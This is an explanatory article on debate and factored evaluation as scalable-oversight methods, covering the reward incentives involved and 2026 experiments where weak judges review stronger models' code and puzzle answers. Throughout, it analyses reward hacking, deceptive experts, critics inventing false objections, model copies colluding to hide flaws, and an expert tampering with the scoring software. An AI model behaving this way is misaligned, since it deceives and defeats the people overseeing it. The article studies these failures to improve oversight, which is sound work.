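# Factored evaluation and debate: when a judge can rely on an opposing expert to explain a reward

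## Rewarding work the judge cannot check

Factored evaluation and debate are two methods for deciding how much to reward an expert's answer when the judge could not have produced the answer and cannot find its faults unaided. Both add a second expert, who gains when the first one loses, and leave the decision to the less capable judge. They belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate while at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The research non-profit Ought developed factored evaluation in 2019 and tested it with human participants because language models could not yet perform the roles.

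### The delegation problem

The *judge* is the person or model that decides the reward. An *expert* is a person or model that produces answers or arguments and is assumed to act only to increase its reward. That assumption comes from Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of a 2019 talk by its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller. For a human expert, the reward may be money, which the judge pays according to how good the work seems. For a model in training, it is the reward signal, a number that the training algorithm uses to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. Few human experts, such as doctors, care only about money, and Stuhlmüller expected to need richer assumptions eventually. But if a reward scheme works on a purely selfish expert, the judge can use it without having to guess at an expert's character.

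For some tasks the expert's selfishness does no harm, because anyone can count the territory on a finished Go board, look up a company's revenue or find out whether Bob bought the book. Ought contrasts these with open-ended tasks, such as designing a great board game or finding a book that will actually help Bob. People usually judge work by its outcome or the reasoning behind it, but on these tasks the judge can check neither. Outcomes may take years to arrive and still be hard to interpret. The judge can't follow the expert's full reasoning either, since people hire experts for knowing more than they do.

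In July 2019, Paul Christiano, a donor to Ought, called it "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment", which Ought quoted in an update that year. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.) He argued that an objective that gets experts to reveal what they know looks like a critical step, and that nobody has a ready-made one. Economists have written a lot about paying agents, but mostly for cases where the employer eventually sees at least part of the result. Existing institutions rely on experts they trust, on someone trustworthy who can follow an expert's explanation, or on outcomes they can observe. Christiano knew of none that did well without any of the three. His praise deserves some discount because he was a donor, but the gap he described does not depend on his opinion of Ought.

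An expert whose work the judge cannot check has a reason to be right only when being right changes the verdict. As a made-up example, suppose a judge rewards 90 percent of right answers, 20 percent of ordinary wrong ones, and 95 percent of wrong ones presented as confident step-by-step derivations. An expert who makes an honest attempt and is right 60 percent of the time earns an average of 0.62 per answer (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), while one who writes only confident wrong derivations earns 0.95.

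A wrong verdict matters more in training than in a single decision, such as a patient believing one bad answer, because each verdict in training changes how the expert answers later questions. With the same numbers, suppose confident derivations make up one in a hundred of the wrong answers at the start. A test at that point will find that the judge rewards about 21 percent of wrong answers (false positives). Once the expert has learned to use confident derivations, the figure rises to 95 percent, even though the judge has not changed.

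*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the central obstacle in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model acts as the judge, as the policy (the model in training) learning to exploit the judge's systematic errors. The problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Such training tends to mistakenly reward behaviors such as sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user. Stopping training early does little to help, because without an answer key nobody can see when rising reward stops meaning better answers.

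*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that a false positive teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only leaves a good answer unrewarded. This slightly understates the harm of false negatives, since a judge who always rejected correct answers of a certain kind would train the expert not to give them. Still, false positives are the errors that an expert intent on persuasion will look for, and the ones an opponent can help prevent.

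### From laser surgery to ten posts

In Ought's running example, someone who wears glasses wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits, and another says yes, because over ten years the surgery will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. The person knows too little about the operation or the experts to tell which one to pay.

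A much smaller question is which factors relevant to the choice appear in the ten most relevant Reddit posts. One expert replies "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and another "fraud, cancer risk". The judge can read the ten posts and reward the list that fits them better. An expert who expects the judge to do that gains nothing from eloquence.

The question of what factors the person should consider falls between these two. The judge again has trouble choosing between the answers "fraud, mutations" and "appearance, effectiveness", though less than before. The judge can ask what the ten posts discuss and what factors the most recent clinical trial mentions, answer both questions by reading, and use the answers to pick the better list. The next questions are how surgery and glasses compare on the chosen factors and what decision follows. With those answered, the judge can return to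 the original answers, yes and no, and reward one.

Ought calls this scheme *factored evaluation*: judging an answer by asking easier subquestions about it, and judging the answers to those in the same way, until a judge can decide directly. Each subquestion goes to a new judge, who sees only that question and the experts' answers to it, so no judge has to understand the whole. At the lowest level, a judge will read the posts, so experts do best to report them accurately. The judge one level up can then use those reports to decide between lists of factors, and so on upward.

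However, reading the ten posts only lets the judge check what the posters wrote. If all ten forgot a common side effect, an accurate list of their concerns will omit it too, and the judge will need another subquestion to uncover it. Someone also has to combine the subanswers at every level, and a judge who combines good subanswers badly will still reward the wrong expert. The scheme therefore needs both subquestions the judge can check and a sound way to combine the answers.

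### Breaking up the evaluation instead of the task

Ought started with *factored generation*, in which participants break a task into easier tasks, delegate those, and assemble the results. For example, one participant might receive a sentence and be asked to list all its nouns. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which a participant would instead decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the question about nouns. Ought gave four reasons for the switch.

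Ought argued that if experts can already produce good answers, people should use that ability as it stands instead of rebuilding it from small steps. In particular, it wanted to use machine learning systems that learn a task end to end, with no prescribed intermediate steps, as long as someone could evaluate their output. Ought also observed that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

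Another reason to favor factored evaluation was that factored generation needed extremely large trees of work for any task of interest. Ought could have had experts summarize whole branches and adversaries choose which branches to open. An adversary would win by finding a place where the breakdown of the task failed. But that is already close to factored evaluation. Evaluation trees also turned out to be large, so this reason carries less weight than it did in March 2019.

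The last reason concerned training. Factored generation gives a model demonstrations to copy. A model that cannot copy them exactly will differ from them somewhere, and the demonstrations don't show which differences are worse. Factored evaluation provides this information by judging which of two answers is better, and that verdict serves as a reward.

This advantage has a drawback that Ought's list omits. A model that imitates careful people picks up both their care and their mistakes, whereas a model that maximizes a judge's verdict will find and exploit the judge's mistakes, including ones no demonstrator would have thought to exploit. The switch made training signals easier to define but made training depend more on the quality of the judging. Ought expected deployed systems to combine generation and evaluation, and as of its 2019 update it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked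 reliably.

### Debate, and who picks the next question

In *debate*, the two experts direct the discussion, instead of the judge writing subquestions as in factored evaluation. Irving and colleagues define debate as a game in which both experts see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. The experts then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each expert tries to maximize its own probability of winning.

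In their example, Alice proposes a vacation in Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward it. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never asked about passports and might not have thought of them. The exchange ends when one expert no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty is no reason to stop, because the judge could have felt sure of Bali before the passport came up and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

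Irving and colleagues compared debate with amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by combining a model's answers to subquestions, and the model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Ought describes factored evaluation as effectively amplification in which the model learns by reinforcement learning. Amplification relies on people to supply the subquestions, so it can fail where good ones are too hard for people to think of, a limit that debate does not have. Debate can also be much shorter. Finding the best of a thousand destinations by comparing pairs takes a tree of subquestions with about ten levels, because each level halves the number of candidates. A debate takes two statements, because a rival who knows of a better destination can name it.

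In debate, the judge gives up control over the agenda, because two interested parties choose the single line of argument that the judge sees. Factored evaluation differs less from debate in practice than in definition, since a judge in Ought's scheme may ask for the best argument that one answer beats the other, which lets the experts choose. Irving and colleagues noted that amplification can also move closer to debate, becoming adversarial if the source of subquestions learns by trying to expose the answerer's inconsistencies.

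Much of the recent experimental work uses a simpler arrangement, *proposer-critic debate*. One expert, the proposer, gives an answer and argues for it. The opponent, or critic, responds without having to offer its own answer, and the judge rules only on the proposer's. Elasky and colleagues tested a version in which the critic may agree or disagree. Kenton and colleagues trained their models on a version in which the critic is rewarded only when the proposer fails.

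In that version, Kenton and colleagues turned the verdict into a reward by sampling the judge eight times on each exchange and giving the proposer *r*, the fraction of votes in its favor. The critic received 1 − *r*. With six of eight votes for the answer, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for length or formatting. In factored evaluation, the judge chooses between two answers, which may be two samples from one model, and the choice is that model's reward signal. In Ought's early human experiments, the misleading expert's reward depended on fooling the judge, but Stuhlmüller explained that the honest expert was only told to be accurate. Those experiments could therefore test whether judges pick the honest answer, but not whether the rewards alone would make anyone honest.

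### Consultancy, the condition without an opponent

To find out what an opponent adds, researchers need a condition without one, such as *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer unopposed. People are ordinarily in this situation when they decide whether to accept what one model has told them, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses consultancy to simulate the supervision in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's ratings supply the reward.

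Consultancy has two versions, and the difference matters for every comparison with debate. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Julian Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy in 2023, assigned the consultant an answer to defend, which was correct in half the cases. In *open consultancy*, the expert chooses which answer to argue for.

When sides are assigned, a judge who believes whatever the consultant claims is right 50 percent of the time, however much the consultant knows. In open consultancy, the same judge is right 80 percent of the time if the consultant picks the correct answer 80 percent of the time. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. This is expected with assigned sides, because more agreement moves accuracy toward 50 percent. Assigned sides are a fair model of the worst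 case, an expert who is as willing to defend a falsehood as a truth. But using them in the consultancy baseline can make debate look better than it is, so Elasky and colleagues chose open consultancy instead.

### What the opponent gives the judge

An opponent can tell the judge that an answer is wrong without giving much evidence. Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The opponent might say only that the program is wrong. It might instead say that the program mishandles repeated values, or that the program returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 3, when the correct output is 3.

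The value of a bare verdict such as "The program is wrong" depends entirely on the critic. A critic whose reward is 1 − *r* has an incentive to call every program wrong, and a message that never varies carries no information. A bare verdict is more informative from a critic without that incentive. The critics that Elasky and colleagues studied were free to agree, and they had not learned to object from training on the judge's verdicts.

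The remark about repeated values is an *objection*, a specific reason not to reward the answer. It shows the judge where to look. But a judge who cannot follow the code has to go by whether the reason sounds right, and a false reason can sound right too. The critic is then an expert rewarded for how convincing its claim seems, as the proposer was at the start.

The list 5, 5, 3 changes this because the judge can run the program on it, and the result does not depend on who proposed the test or why. In the coding tasks that Elasky and colleagues used, useful critics typically supplied counterexample inputs like this one.

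The judge still has to do the checking. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges who treat a critic's statement as a claim to verify from judges who treat it as testimony to summarize. A judge who summarizes gains no more from even the most precise counterexample than from "the program is wrong". *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* goes furthest toward verification, in a setting with one model and no opponent. Under its protocol, acceptance depends only on passed checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through.

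## Why an opponent might reveal the flaw

An opponent helps the judge only if it reveals what is actually wrong with an answer. The argument that it will do so has five premises:

- The opponent knows the flaw.
- It earns more by revealing the flaw than by keeping quiet or objecting to something else.
- It can state the flaw in a form that the judge can check, within whatever length the rules allow.
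- The judge checks the objection and rules correctly.
- All of this remains true after both experts have trained on the judge's verdicts.

If the premises hold, the first expert loses its reward when its answer has a flaw, so it gets the most reward by giving answers without flaws. The prospect of an opponent should then keep the expert honest even when none appears. Irving and colleagues therefore thought that experts could answer questions without a debate once training was over.

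### A program that builds trees

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a programming task, "Construct a tree", in which an opponent's objection changed the verdict. In a rooted tree, nodes branch down from a single top node, the root, and a node's subtree is that node plus everything below it. Given two numbers, n and s, a program has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists.

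The proposer's program tested only whether s was less than n, which is too weak. In the sum of subtree sizes, each node counts once for itself and once for every node above it. The root counts once and each of the other n − 1 nodes counts at least twice, so the smallest possible sum is 1 + 2(n − 1), or 2n − 1. A star, in which every other node hangs directly from the root, has this sum. With three nodes, a star gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and a chain gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so no tree gives 3. But the input n = 3, s = 3 passes the program's test because 3 is not less than 3.

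Without a critic, the judge accepted the program. It retraced the sample inputs and a trivial edge case and put the results in a table that looked like verification, but it never constructed an input that would expose the weak test. When a critic pointed to the lower bound and gave a failing case, the judge derived the bound itself, traced an input like n = 3, s = 3, and rejected the program, which it could do without being good at competitive programming.

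If the critic had not known about the flaw, it might have run the same samples as the judge, found nothing and agreed, leaving the judge more confident in a wrong program. If the rules had required an objection, the critic would have had to invent one, perhaps by claiming that the program was too slow for large trees. A judge that believed this claim would have rejected the program, but the same claim could equally have led it to reject a correct one.

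A critic that knows the flaw may have no reason to mention it. If both experts earn a reward whenever the judge accepts the program, the critic does best by praising it. The judge is then worse off than with no critic, because the praise looks like independent confirmation that the program is sound.

Or the critic may want to reveal the flaw but manage to say only that the test looks too weak. The proposer can reply that every subtree contains at least one node, so the sum is always at least n. This is true, but it doesn't show that every sum from n upward is possible, and a judge who cannot work out the bound may not notice that.

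Elasky and colleagues also describe a case in which the judge failed. A program used a formula that was correct for n ≥ 1 but wrong for n = 0, and the critic correctly pointed to n = 0. The judge wrote a verification table in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case, but the code contained no such case. When n was 0, the loop never ran, a variable kept the value 1, and the program printed 4. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence, although the critic had given it the decisive input and it needed only to trace a few lines.

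Training can break a setup that otherwise works. A proposer may learn to write programs that fail only on inputs no critic tries, and a critic may learn that an invented failure wins as often as a real one. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both experts learn to be honest and, with no lies left to practice on, forget how to point them out, so that whichever starts lying again wins for a while. Training against opponents saved from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles, but the researchers knew of no guarantee that it would.

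### What the first expert gains by being right

This simple model is only an illustration of how the premises combine. Let k be the find rate, the probability that the opponent finds the flaw in a flawed answer, p the probability that the judge accepts a true objection, and q the probability that it accepts a false one. The first expert earns 1 if the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise, while the opponent earns 1 if the judge rejects the answer and 0 otherwise. The opponent therefore always objects, and the judge rejects the answer whenever it accepts the objection.

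With a flawed answer, the opponent either finds the flaw and makes a true objection, or fails to find it and makes a false one. The judge rejects the answer with probability kp + (1 − k)q. With a sound answer, every objection is false, and the judge rejects with probability q. The first expert's gain from being right is the difference:

kp + (1 − k)q − q = k(p − q)

If p equals q, the expert gains nothing by being right, however many flaws the opponent finds. If q is larger than p, the expert does better by being wrong.

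| k | p | q | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Raising q from 0.3 to 0.85 makes the judge reject more flawed answers, 89 percent instead of 78, but the judge also rejects most sound answers, so an expert gains little by being right. Measuring only false positives would miss this harm. Suppose that careful checking raises an expert's chance of being right from 60 to 90 percent. This increases the expert's expected reward by 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.144 with the more discerning judge (q = 0.3), but by only 0.012 with the more credulous one (q = 0.85). If checking takes any effort, the smaller gain may not justify it.

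The opponent's find rate is an average over different kinds of errors, and the first expert has some influence over which kinds its answers contain. If the opponent finds 80 percent of ordinary errors but only 10 percent of a subtler kind, an expert who makes only the subtler errors loses just 0.06 by being wrong, even with a good judge (last row of the table).

The difference p − q also determines what the opponent does. An opponent that has found a flaw wins with probability p if it reveals the flaw and with probability q if it makes up an objection. Rewarding the opponent for a rejection therefore gives it a reason to reveal the flaw only to the extent that the judge can tell true objections from false ones, so this incentive can't make up for a poor judge.

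The model leaves out the judge's own ability to spot errors, the first expert's replies, and differences among objections. For example, a false objection with a fake counterexample may be much more convincing than a vague one. In training, an opponent would look for the false objections with the highest q, just as the first expert would look for the flaws with the lowest k.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

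Irving and colleagues rested the case for debate on one central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. In the terms of the model, k and p have to stay high, and q low, for any lie an expert might choose. They regarded this as an empirical question in each setting. If it is true, they hoped, then in every Nash equilibrium both experts will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.)

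Irving and colleagues illustrate why lying might be hard with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The honest player says that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that it is an eye and calls it a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would show green at the top or bottom of such a thin rectangle. The liar has to make each new lie fit the photograph and the earlier lies, which is harder than describing what the photograph shows. They found it extremely difficult to lie when players knew the game, but they played it informally, and most disputes lack evidence as decisive as a photograph.

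The rules also favor refutation, because an expert can win by showing that one of the other side's arguments is wrong, however many it offered. But judges may not apply this rule. Irving and colleagues suspected that a judge might keep believing an emotionally convincing point after learning that the same expert had made a misleading one. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge arguments by prior beliefs rather than by their logic. When the judge already believes the lie, a true objection sounds wrong, so p may be low in the very cases where the judge most needs the opponent.

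In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied a simplified game, *feature debate*, in which they could prove when the truth wins. A world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers, then take turns revealing N features each while the judge updates an estimate. A debater's reward is how much closer its answer is than its rival's to the judge's final estimate. Nobody lies about a feature, because the rival would point out the lie and the judge could test it. The game's assumptions include most of what the argument for debate requires, and after answering, the debaters choose only which features to reveal.

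If the answer depends on at most N features, the judge reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

An honest debater can lose when the question requires more evidence from one side than from the other. Suppose the question is whether ten features all equal 1. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each debater can reveal five. If all ten equal 1, the honest debater reveals five of them, but the judge still puts the chance that the rest are 1 at only 1 in 32. The dishonest debater wins by revealing features unrelated to the question.

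Other debates remain unstable to the end. When the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, a single unrevealed feature can reverse the answer. A judge who expects most features to be 0 will feel confident after each revealed 1 and change sides at the next. Debaters can also stall. One raises an unlikely problem, and the other has to use a turn showing an equally unlikely fact that solves it. In the Bali example, one debater objects that the passport would not arrive in time, and the other answers that expedited service is available. Kovařík and Carey constructed debates in which the honest debater needs many turns to rebut a single argument.

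They also proposed testing a debate by swapping the order in which the debaters speak, and distrusting it if the payoffs change much. If the judge would end at 0.7 with one order and 0.3 with the other, the possible error is at least half the gap, or 0.2. But finding no change proves little. In the question about ten features, the judge ends at 1 in 32 whichever debater goes first, and is wrong both times.

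Results are better when features affect the answer in more orderly ways. If each feature is independent evidence for or against the answer, as when weighing the pros and cons of a car, their order no longer matters. The remaining error depends on the difference between the evidence each side had no time to present. If the debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, the judge can stop once the losing side can no longer catch up. In another case, each feature is half as important as the one before it, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2<sup>⌊√N⌋</sup>, where L is the largest amount by which the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. With L = 1, nine rounds reduce the error to at most one eighth.

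In "Construct a tree", the critic needs only one input to refute the program. The proposer's task resembles the question about ten features, but there are too many possible inputs for any proposer to go through. Still, a judge need not keep doubting the program until someone has tried every input. Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. A more suspicious judge would notice that the opponent had shown no relevant feature equal to 0, and would conclude that there probably wasn't one.

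### Rivals who can conceal but cannot lie

Economists have studied what can be inferred from silence in games where interested parties can reveal or withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the conventional view that competition among such parties brings out everything relevant, and finds that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Such a person can treat silence as bad news. For example, if a seller could show a test result but doesn't, the buyer assumes that the result was poor.

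Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties can reduce or even eliminate a decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill if the parties' interests are opposed enough. Competition alone is not generally enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. Their result is the closest to what debate needs, because the judge by definition knows less than the experts. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as requiring that, in each state of the world, some sender wants that state to be known. Opposed rewards meet this condition because the opponent wants the judge to know when an answer is flawed, and the first expert wants the judge to know when it is sound.

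An opponent can prove a program wrong with one input, but the first expert usually can't prove it right, even if it wants the judge to know. The judge therefore has to treat the opponent's silence as evidence that the program is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on the find rate k, the probability that the opponent finds a flaw when there is one. Suppose that 40 percent of answers are flawed, that the opponent reveals every flaw it finds, and that the judge can dismiss false objections at once. If k = 0.8, silence lowers the probability of a flaw from 40 to about 12 percent (0.08 out of 0.68). If k = 0.2, the probability falls only to about 35 percent.

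The opponent must also look for a flaw before it can reveal one. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how information is gathered and favors competition. Dividing the work can help. Suppose an investigator earns a bonus only if a decision departs from the status quo. After finding evidence for a change, the investigator has good reason to stop before finding evidence against it, because the two might cancel out. A second investigator whose bonus depends on preventing the change will look for the evidence against it.

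But adding a rival can leave the decision maker worse off, even if the rival has opposed interests. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) found this in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, which studied senders who hold different evidence, and sometimes none, and who may face a cost to disclose it. A sender facing that cost discloses only if silence would leave the decision maker with too unfavorable a belief. If a rival is also likely to speak, the sender expects the rival's evidence, on average, to move that belief toward the truth, which makes silence less damaging. Each sender therefore discloses less when the other discloses more.

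Kartik and colleagues found the reverse when concealing evidence is costly and disclosing it is not. A sender who hides evidence expects the rival's message to undo part of the benefit, so hiding becomes less attractive, and the decision maker always gains from another sender. One example of such a cost is the $70 million fine Honda received in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. When neither concealing nor disclosing has a cost, each sender discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone.

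For debate, this is a reason to penalize concealment and make explanation easy. Kenton and colleagues penalized critiques above a word limit, which discourages critics from fully explaining any objection that needs more words. They had a good reason for the limit, since without it the critic won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The senders in Kartik and colleagues' model cannot lie, so the warning against penalizing explanation applies only loosely to critics who can.

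Christiano objects that economics mostly assumes an observable outcome. The disclosure models don't need one, but they do need evidence that nobody can fake. Kartik and colleagues note that the usual justification for this assumption is a large penalty for anyone whose report turns out to be false, which requires someone to discover that it is false. A judge can check a report about a program by running the program on the reported input, but perhaps nobody can check a report about a research plan. In that case, Christiano's objection applies to the evidence too.

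### Two copies of one model

Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both proposer and critic. Irving and colleagues had recommended using the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) on both sides, because an expert much stronger than its opponent could tell lies the opponent cannot refute. However, copies of one model might avoid pointing out each other's flaws.

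If the proposer earns r and the critic earns 1 − r, they cannot both profit from concealing a flaw. If revealing a flaw would cut the proposer's reward from 0.9 to 0.2, a critic who conceals it gives the proposer an extra 0.7 and loses 0.7 itself. Trading favors across debates doesn't help either, since their combined reward over any number of debates is also fixed. Irving and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about experts who remember earlier debates.

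Training credits each role with its own reward. If it instead gave the shared model the sum of the two, every debate would earn a reward of 1 and the model would learn nothing from the verdict. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the sum did vary slightly because of penalties for length and formatting. The two roles could gain together only by avoiding those penalties, which is harmless.

Experts can gain by colluding once their rewards are no longer opposed. Kovařík and Carey give the examples of rewarding both debaters when both answers seem good and penalizing both when the debate is inconclusive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both experts for acting honestly and saw the same danger. Nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so two experts could agree on a consistent set of lies and collect the reward. An expert able to tamper with the software could also rewrite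 the game so that both sides always win.

This argument assumes that experts care only about reward. Two copies that both wanted a particular piece of code to be used might be willing to give up 0.7 in reward to keep quiet about its flaw. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each expert read the other's activations, the values computed inside the network as it works. Intentional lies would then be trivial to discover, though possibly still hard to refute before a judge. The critic may also stay silent because it shares the proposer's blind spots and misses the flaw. Opposed rewards don't fix this, and the judge can't distinguish this silence from deliberate silence.

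### Sound answers and concessions

Giving the opponent 1 − r makes collusion unprofitable, but it also means that when the answer is sound, the opponent can gain only by misleading the judge. With the earlier values of k = 0.8, p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, and with 40 percent of answers flawed, the opponent wins 28.8 percent of debates with true objections and 20.4 percent with false ones, so about 41 percent of its wins come from misleading the judge. If the first expert improves until only 10 percent of its answers are flawed, that share rises to about 79 percent.

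The reward for looking for flaws falls at the same time. Searching adds k(p − q) to the opponent's chance of winning, but only when the answer is flawed. Averaged over all answers, this gain drops from 0.19 to 0.05 as the share of flawed answers falls from 40 to 10 percent. The forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared could happen this way, because as the first expert becomes more honest, the opponent gets less practice at finding flaws and more at inventing them.

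Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic. In the "Honest Broker" prompt, they told it to confirm correct solutions and criticize only material flaws. In the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, they told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic's reward was 1 − r with both prompts. This reward discouraged the critic from following the Honest Broker prompt when the solution was correct, because a false objection might have earned it more.

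Making an opponent's reward depend on the answer's rejection pressures the opponent to attack sound answers. Rewards can be opposed without creating this pressure. In Irving and colleagues' game, experts who give the same answer compete over who supports it better, so nobody has to lie. In feature debate, two debaters who give the same answer tie at zero, whatever the judge concludes.

Suppose instead that the opponent earns 0 for agreeing, 1 for an objection that succeeds, and −1 for one that fails, while the first expert gets the opposite score. If a false objection succeeds with probability q = 0.3, it earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the opponent does better to agree. A true objection that succeeds with probability p = 0.9 earns 0.8 on average. But if q = 0.85, a false objection earns 0.7 on average, and the opponent will keep making them. This rule discourages false objections only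 if the judge already rejects more than half of them.

In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, the critic may agree with the other expert, so both can win or both can lose. In the model pairings where debate helped, the protocol did not lead judges to reject noticeably more sound answers. But nobody trained the critics on those verdicts, so the experiment gives little evidence about what such a rule would reward. Suppose the critic received a reward of 1 whenever the judge's verdict matched its own position. If the judge accepted 95 percent of the answers that both experts endorsed, and rejected 90 percent of the flawed answers when the critic revealed the flaw, a critic who had found a flaw would average 0.95 by concealing it and 0.9 by revealing it. Letting the critic agree is safe only if it gets less reward for agreeing with a flawed answer than for exposing the flaw.

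Conceding in the middle of a debate is harder still. Elasky and colleagues did not let either side switch positions once a round had begun, and Irving and colleagues treated a change of argument as defeat. In their vacation example, Alice loses if she drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, because Bali has already beaten Alaska. This keeps debates short, but an opponent who realizes that its objection was mistaken has to keep defending it. If only winning counts, an opponent who expects to lose may also gamble on a misleading claim. Irving and colleagues thought that graded scores might discourage this, because a claim that usually made the result worse would lower the opponent's average score.

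An alternative is to use a different pair of experts at every step and reward each expert only for its own statement. The expert making the seventh statement would then have no reason to defend a lie or a mistake in the second. But the judge would have to score each statement separately, which can be harder than deciding who won the whole debate. Similarly, an amateur who can tell who won a game of Go often can't tell which moves were mistakes.

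## Whether the opponent knows more than the judge

An opponent who is good at finding flaws doesn't help a judge who would have found the same flaws alone. A language model is usually better at checking an answer than at producing one, and researchers call this difference within a single model the *generator-verifier gap*. The *critic-judge gap* instead compares the opponent, or critic, with the judge. It is the critic's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones, minus the same skill in a judge who sees only the answer. The judge can learn something from the critic's verdict only if this gap is positive.

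Elasky and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B solved 68 percent of a set of programming problems and, as a critic, classified 80 percent of its own programs correctly. The smaller gpt-oss-20B, judging without a critic, classified 83 percent of them correctly. It rejected about 60 percent of the wrong programs, while the critic objected to only 47 percent. The judge would have become less accurate if it had adopted the critic's opinions.

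A positive generator-verifier gap also shows only that the critic is right more often than it would be if it approved every program. A critic that approved every program would be right exactly as often as the proposer, so the gap equals the share of answers to which the critic rightly objects minus the share to which it wrongly objects. For gpt-oss-120B, this is 15.1% minus 3.0%, or 12.1 percentage points.

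### Five pairings of experts and judges

In each of the five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge. Three pairings worked on 976 problems from CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming problems with hidden tests. The other two worked on the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example pairs of colored grids, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right. The judge could see the whole problem and the answer. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had found weak effects or none in that setting in 2024.

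Elasky and colleagues compared four conditions. In opening-only consultancy, the judge saw only the proposer's answer, and in full consultancy it also read the proposer's speeches defending that answer. In opening-only debate, the judge saw the answer and the critic's first statement, which could agree or disagree. Full debate added two rounds of speeches in which both experts spoke simultaneously.

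Accuracy would flatter a judge who accepts everything. If 74 of 100 answers are right, such a judge is 74 percent accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *macro-F1*, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. For each of these two classes,

F1 = 2c / (2c + e)

where c is the number of answers in the class that the judge labels correctly and e is the total number of mistaken verdicts. Macro-F1 is the average of the two values. The judge who accepts everything scores 148/(148 + 26) = 0.85 on the right answers and 0 on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.43. A perfect judge scores 1.

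The last two columns of the table give differences in macro-F1 in points (hundredths). The critic-judge gaps follow from Elasky and colleagues' published error counts.

| Experts / judge | Task | Solve rates, expert / judge | Critic's accuracy | Critic-judge gap | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 89% | +19 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 91% | +16 | +14.0 |
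| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 78% | +12 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 80% | −6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | 76% | +1 | −0.2 |

Debate helped in the three pairings with a large gap between critic and judge and had no significant effect in the other two, although every critic was better at checking than at solving. The null results don't rule out a gain of up to 3 to 5 points. The gains for Gemini and Opus are also uncertain because there were only about 120 puzzles. Their 95 percent intervals are about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Opus.

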